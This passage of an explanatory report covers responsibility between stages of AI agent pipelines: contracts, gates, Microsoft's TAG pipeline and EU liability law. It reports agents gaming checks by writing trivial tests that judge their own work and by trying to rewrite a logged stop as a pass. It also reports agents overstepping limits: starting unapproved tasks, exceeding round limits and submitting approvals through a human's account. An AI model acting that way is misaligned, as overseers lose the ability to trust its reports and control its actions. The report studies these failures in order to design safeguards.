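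The choice depends mainly on whether the earlier stage can influence the final judge. In C3's mathematics problems, no plan could change the correct answer, but in the test-writing experiment, the agent wrote the tests that judged it. If the researchers' held-out tests had scored the code instead, trivial tests would have earned nothing extra, and ordinary training would have favoured tests that helped the agent write a correct program. When an independent judge is available, using it is probably better than giving up the information in downstream results.

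Independence can be hard to arrange in a real pipeline. In the Anthropic engineer's three-agent design, the generator helps negotiate the contract that the evaluator will use to judge its work. A coder's notes can steer a reviewer away from a weak spot. The fallback in `kernS` also affects later measurements, because it turns crashes into wrong answers that a test may not catch. If the coder were rewarded when later stages reported fewer errors, training would favour such fallbacks.

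A compromise is to count observed rewards for the next few steps and use a forecast for later ones. In the camera experiment, counting more steps tended to improve performance but also made cheating more likely. A developer could therefore reward a planner for the coder's actual result on independent tests, but use a forecast of the reviewer's verdict, which the planner might be able to influence.

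Developers can also use observed results to check the overseer instead of rewarding the agent. Zhang treats the scores of judges and critics as stand-ins for credit until someone compares them with the results of actual runs. A developer could run the later stages for a sample of messages and see whether the overseer had ranked those messages correctly. This check also needs an independent judge, because if the agent's own tests scored the runs, an overseer that approved trivial tests would seem to predict results best.

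## Acceptance rules and legal responsibility between stages

People who run a pipeline can decide in advance what each stage must deliver to the next. If something goes wrong, they can check a stage's work against those requirements instead of arguing about what it should have done. Programmers have long done this for the parts of a program, using a method called *design by contract*.

### Design by contract

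*Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) explains the method with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must pay 100 francs and provide a package that weighs at most 5 kg and measures at most 2 metres in each dimension. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but does not have to deal with a package that is too heavy or has not been paid for.

A function in a program can have a similar contract. Its *precondition* is what must be true when other code calls it, and its *postcondition* is what it guarantees in return. If a call breaks the precondition, the bug is in the calling code. If the call meets the precondition but the result breaks the postcondition, the bug is in the function.

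The stages of a pipeline can divide responsibility in the same way:

| What happened | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| The work breaks the receiver's precondition | The sender |
| The work meets the precondition, but the receiver's own output breaks its guarantee | The receiver |
| The sender delivers everything it guaranteed, but the receiver needs more | Whoever wrote the two contracts |

Meyer also has a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which neither side can add requirements that the contract leaves out, apart from general rules such as the law. The SWE-bench Verified test that required the unmentioned name `get_annotation` would break this rule.

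Meyer opposes "defensive programming", in which every part of a program checks for every possible problem. He argues that the extra checks add complexity and so create new places for bugs, and that only one side should be responsible for each condition. This advice suits ordinary functions better than AI stages, because an AI stage can keep its guarantee on one run and break it on the next. A receiver may therefore have good reason to check again, though the contract still determines who was at fault.

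Leaving a precondition out of code can be expensive. The European rocket Ariane 5 crashed about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996, costing about half a billion dollars. In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) trace the crash to guidance software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number describing the flight into a 16-bit integer, which works only if the number is below 32,768. Engineers had correctly worked out that the number would stay below this limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, so they left the conversion unprotected to save computing power. On Ariane 5's trajectory, the number exceeded the limit. The requirement was recorded only in an obscure part of a document, not in the code.

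Jézéquel and Meyer think that a precondition in the code would probably have prevented the crash, because the team would have checked every call against it. Meyer had an interest in that conclusion because he promoted Eiffel, a programming language with built-in contracts. The article's web page links to a critic who disagrees.

### A sample contract for a coding handoff

The invented contract below is for the `kernS` repair. The sender is the coding agent that writes the patch, and the receiver is the agent or person who will extend the function.

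| Clause | The sender's duty | How the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tests | Every test that passed before the change still passes | A program reruns the tests on a clean copy |
| Declared changes | The patch changes only the listed files, and the note mentions any change to error handling | A program compares the files, and a reviewer looks for undeclared fallbacks |
| Evidence | The note lists each check, with its command, its result and the version of the code | A program repeats the commands |
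| Known doubts | The note lists untested inputs, assumptions and unfinished work | The receiver accepts or refuses each item |
| Right to return | The sender repairs or withdraws work that breaks a clause | The receiver has two working days to return the work and must name the broken clause |

The sender needs some protection too. Whoever orders the repair must supply the bug report, the right version of the code and a test suite that runs. If they supply an outdated version, the sender isn't to blame when the patch doesn't fit.

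Under this contract, if the note mentions the fallback in the `kernS` patch, the receiver can refuse the patch or accept it and take on the risk. If the note omits the fallback, the patch breaks the contract even though it passes every test.

The clause on earlier tests has the strongest evidence, since agents do clearly worse on code with inherited failures. Some evidence also suggests that stating which changes are allowed helps. In a pilot by Qu and colleagues, a coding agent never went beyond its task when the prompt stated what was in and out of scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not.

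The contract wouldn't have caught the problem in `parse-crontab`, where the agent's code passed the earlier tests and the agent had no obvious reason to declare a doubt. The receiver would have to fix the problem itself and could ask for a new clause next time.

### Gates in a coding workflow

A *gate* is a check that work must pass before the next stage can start. Abdo and Brom (2026) designed a workflow with several gates for the coding agent Claude Code and studied its logs in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. Its six stages are a record of decisions, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. They used it on nine pieces of work, including a Fortran program, several books and the paper itself. By the end of the study, the agents had completed 288 of 581 planned tasks.

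| Gate | What it checks | What it caught | What got past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's approval | Each document, before the next stage | No count available | Four new tasks that the user had not clearly approved |
| Reviewing agent | Each document, against a fixed list of defects | 75 "blocking" findings in 111 reports | Unknown, since nobody checked the documents independently |
| File check | Whether the agents changed only the files they had declared | Undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks | Undeclared changes that the managing agent recorded as acceptable |

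The reviewing agent reported a blocking fault in the first version of 15 of the 20 documents it saw, including every specification and every task list. Common faults were technical claims without proof, vague success criteria and tests that nobody could run as written. Its instructions were to expect no defect most of the time, but only 5 of its 111 reports were clean, so some of its findings may have been false alarms.

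The file check caught changes in 11 cases, only one of which came from an agent carrying out a task. Six came from a program that synchronised the files with cloud storage. In three, the managing agent had made changes at the authors' request or with their authorisation. The remaining case came from a test command.

The rules required a stop after any undeclared change, but the check stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases. The managing agent both ran the check and decided what to do about the result. In one case, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry remained, but the work continued.

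The four unapproved tasks arose when the managing agent asked the authors whether to replace the figures in a book chapter and took an ambiguous reply as consent. The reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the tasks, but the managing agent edited them and started the work within two minutes, without asking the authors. They later had to order the work undone.

Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the file check and enforce the stop, so that the agent can't overrule it. They haven't tested this, but they cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues that supports it. In that study, agents exceeded limits that were set only in their instructions, and one ran for 67 rounds when its limit was 30.

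The study can't show how many faults the gates prevented, because Abdo and Brom didn't run the same work without them. They were also the workflow's only users, and Claude Code both wrote the logs and analysed them under their direction.

### Tests between stages at Microsoft

*TAG* (Melamed, Zukerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes rules for Microsoft Sentinel, a security product. Each rule searches a customer's logs for a certain kind of activity. An agent first turns an idea into a database query. Later stages classify the activity, identify the people and machines involved, write a description and check how many results the rule produces.

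Each of the three main stages has its own tests. For example, ordinary programs check whether a query runs, and AI judges assess whether it fits the original idea. If a test fails, the agent gets a specific error message and tries again. It can give up if the data it needs don't exist.

| Stage | Programmed tests | AI judges | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query | 12–14 | 2–3 | 47.5% |
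| Classify the activity | 2 | 3 | 87.3% |
| Identify people and machines | 1 | 3 | 90.2% |
| Write the description | Not given | Not given | 98.9% |
| Check the number of results | Not given | Not given | 96.2% |

Of 931 ideas, 331 became finished rules. The high pass rates after the first stage are some evidence that the accepted queries were usable, although the later tasks were also easier.

To test how much the gates helped, Melamed and colleagues ran the classification stage on 50 rules with different parts switched off. With the full system, 80% of the results passed all five tests. The share fell to 68% without the AI judges, 64% without any tests during the work and 58% without retries. The full system used about 133,000 tokens per result, roughly 2.5 times as many as the reduced versions.

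These figures probably overstate the improvement in quality. The researchers graded the results with the same five tests that the full system had used for its retries, so the system could have fitted its work to those tests. They also don't report how useful the 331 rules were to customers, or how many of the 600 rejected ideas would have made good rules. They tuned the judges to reject doubtful work because a bad rule would reach every customer.

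### What gates cost

A gate is worthwhile if the faults it catches would cost more later than the gate costs now:

net saving per handoff = (share with a fault × share of faults caught × extra cost of a late repair) − cost of the check − cost of false alarms

Suppose 10% of handoffs have a fault, the gate catches 60% of them, and a late repair takes 300 minutes longer than an early one. The gate then saves 0.10 × 0.60 × 300 = 18 minutes per handoff. If each check takes 10 minutes and false alarms add an average of 3 minutes, the net saving is 5 minutes. If only 5% of handoffs have a fault, the gate saves 9 minutes but takes about 13. The same gate could still be worth having if a missed fault might injure someone.

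Repeated checks can use up much of the saving. In the three projects for which Abdo and Brom still had at least some transcripts of the managing agent's sessions, repeat reviews that the workflow didn't call for took 75.3% of the reviewing agent's recorded tokens. Some repeat reviews were useful, though. Of 30 that followed a report without a blocking fault, 6 reported a blocking fault in the revised document.

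A gate is also one more stage check, so agents can spend their effort on passing it. In the Microsoft pipeline, some queries failed one test because they returned no results. When the agent broadened them, they failed another because they no longer matched the original idea. The agent sometimes alternated between the two failures until it ran out of attempts. More tests would make this worse unless the agent could also learn from them which requirement mattered most.

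Human approval adds little if nobody reads the work. For example, reviewers at the company that doubled its output approved many more changes without comment. Abdo and Brom cite a more extreme case from Manji's study at a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of 263 later merges, 71 had only an approval that an AI agent submitted through the technical lead's account, so the log would have shown them as approved by a human.

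A company can prevent that problem by keeping agents out of its reviewers' accounts. It could check whether the reviewers are reading the work by occasionally adding a known, harmless fault and seeing whether anyone notices.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

When different companies run the stages, the law may add duties beyond those they agree on. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act covers supply chains for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used to select job applicants. The *provider* of such a system must make sure it meets the Act's requirements.

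The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a European Commission page, has the text as of 27 July 2026. A company can become the provider of a system that another company built:

| What happens | Who becomes the provider |
|---|---|
| A company puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market | That company, though contracts can allocate the duties differently |
| A company substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | That company |
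| A company changes the purpose of another AI system, which makes it high-risk | That company |
| A manufacturer sells a product under its own name with a high-risk AI system as a safety component | The manufacturer, for certain regulated products |

In the first three cases, the original provider loses that role but still has to help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, specifies that this help includes technical documents, access for testing, and information about known limitations and ways the system can fail. This is close to the "known doubts" clause in the sample contract. The original provider doesn't owe this help if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

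Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system. The agreement must set out the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose AI models.

These rules apply only if the finished system is a high-risk AI system. An ordinary program doesn't become one just because an AI wrote it. Even where the rules apply, it may be hard to tell who has which role. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's categories. The amendments have also delayed a core part of the Act, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), so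 a company needs to check which duties already apply to its system.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties for companies, but an injured customer will usually want compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim it without proving that a company was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU countries must write it into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

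Software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, counts as a product under the new directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Code that is merely hard for the next programmer to extend is therefore not defective in this sense.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover a company's losses, damage to the product itself or purely financial losses. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand would therefore be liable for harm to people but not for lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

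If a defective component makes a product unsafe, the injured person can claim from the maker of the product, the maker of the component, or both. The two makers are liable "jointly and severally", which means either may have to pay the full amount. The one that pays can try to recover some of the money from the other under national law. A small software company that supplies a component can protect itself by getting the product's maker to waive this right in their contract, but no contract can limit what either company owes the injured person.

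The directive lists several defences, but passing an agreed set of tests isn't one of them. The maker of a component can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or from the product maker's instructions. A manufacturer that still controls a product's software can't escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale.

### A heater that passes its tests

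Suppose a company in the EU makes smart home heaters and buys the temperature-control code from a supplier. The supplier's AI agent writes the code, which passes all the agreed tests. But none of the tests covers a failed temperature sensor, and if the sensor fails, the code keeps using the last reading. In 2028, the sensor in a new heater fails. The heater never switches off and causes a fire, which injures a customer and destroys her furniture. Her losses from the injuries and furniture come to €50,000. She also loses €3,000 of stock she kept for her business.

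| Who may have to pay | Whom | How much | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater company | Customer | €50,000 | Little, if the court finds the heater defective |
| Supplier | Customer | Up to the same €50,000, which she can collect only once | Whether the supplied code counts as a product, and whether a defence applies |
| Supplier | Heater company | Some or all of what the heater company paid | The contract, national law and any waiver |
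| Developer of the AI model | Customer, heater company or supplier | Possibly nothing | Whether a model that wrote the code but isn't part of the heater can count as the cause |

The €3,000 of stock falls outside the directive because the customer used it only for business. She would need another legal basis to claim for it, such as a national rule on negligence. The agent is not liable, since only a person or an organisation can be a manufacturer under the directive.

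The supplier might argue that it delivered only source code. The directive's introduction excludes "the mere source code of software" as information, but also treats software developers as manufacturers. The customer could reply that the code became part of the heater and controlled it. Courts haven't settled this because the directive doesn't yet apply to any product.

The supplier could also blame the heater company's instructions. That defence would be strong if the specification had told the agent to keep using the last reading, and weaker if it hadn't mentioned failed sensors. The supplier might still argue that the heater needed a separate safety switch, which would make the defect part of the product's design.

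The sample contract would mainly affect claims between the two companies. If the supplier had listed "sensor failure: untested" among its known doubts and the heater company had accepted the code anyway, the heater company would probably find it harder to recover its money. If the supplier's agent had identified the problem but left it off the list, the heater company would have a better claim. Neither fact would reduce what the customer could claim. Replaying the agent's run might show how the fault got into the code, but not which company had a duty to test for it.

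Records from the handoff could also decide the case. The customer normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to hand over relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if they refuse. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that the defect or link is likely and technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. A log that the agent could rewrite, as in Abdo and Brom's workflow, would be weak evidence for the companies' defence.

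### Proposals for further rules

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. According to Stanciuc, members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring them back. Socialists and Greens wanted a new law, and one Green member wanted it to cover AI testing and development too. A leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discuss the gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a supply chain.

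The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of a US bill, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In the heater case, a court would have to decide whether writing unsafe code for a paying client was such an action.
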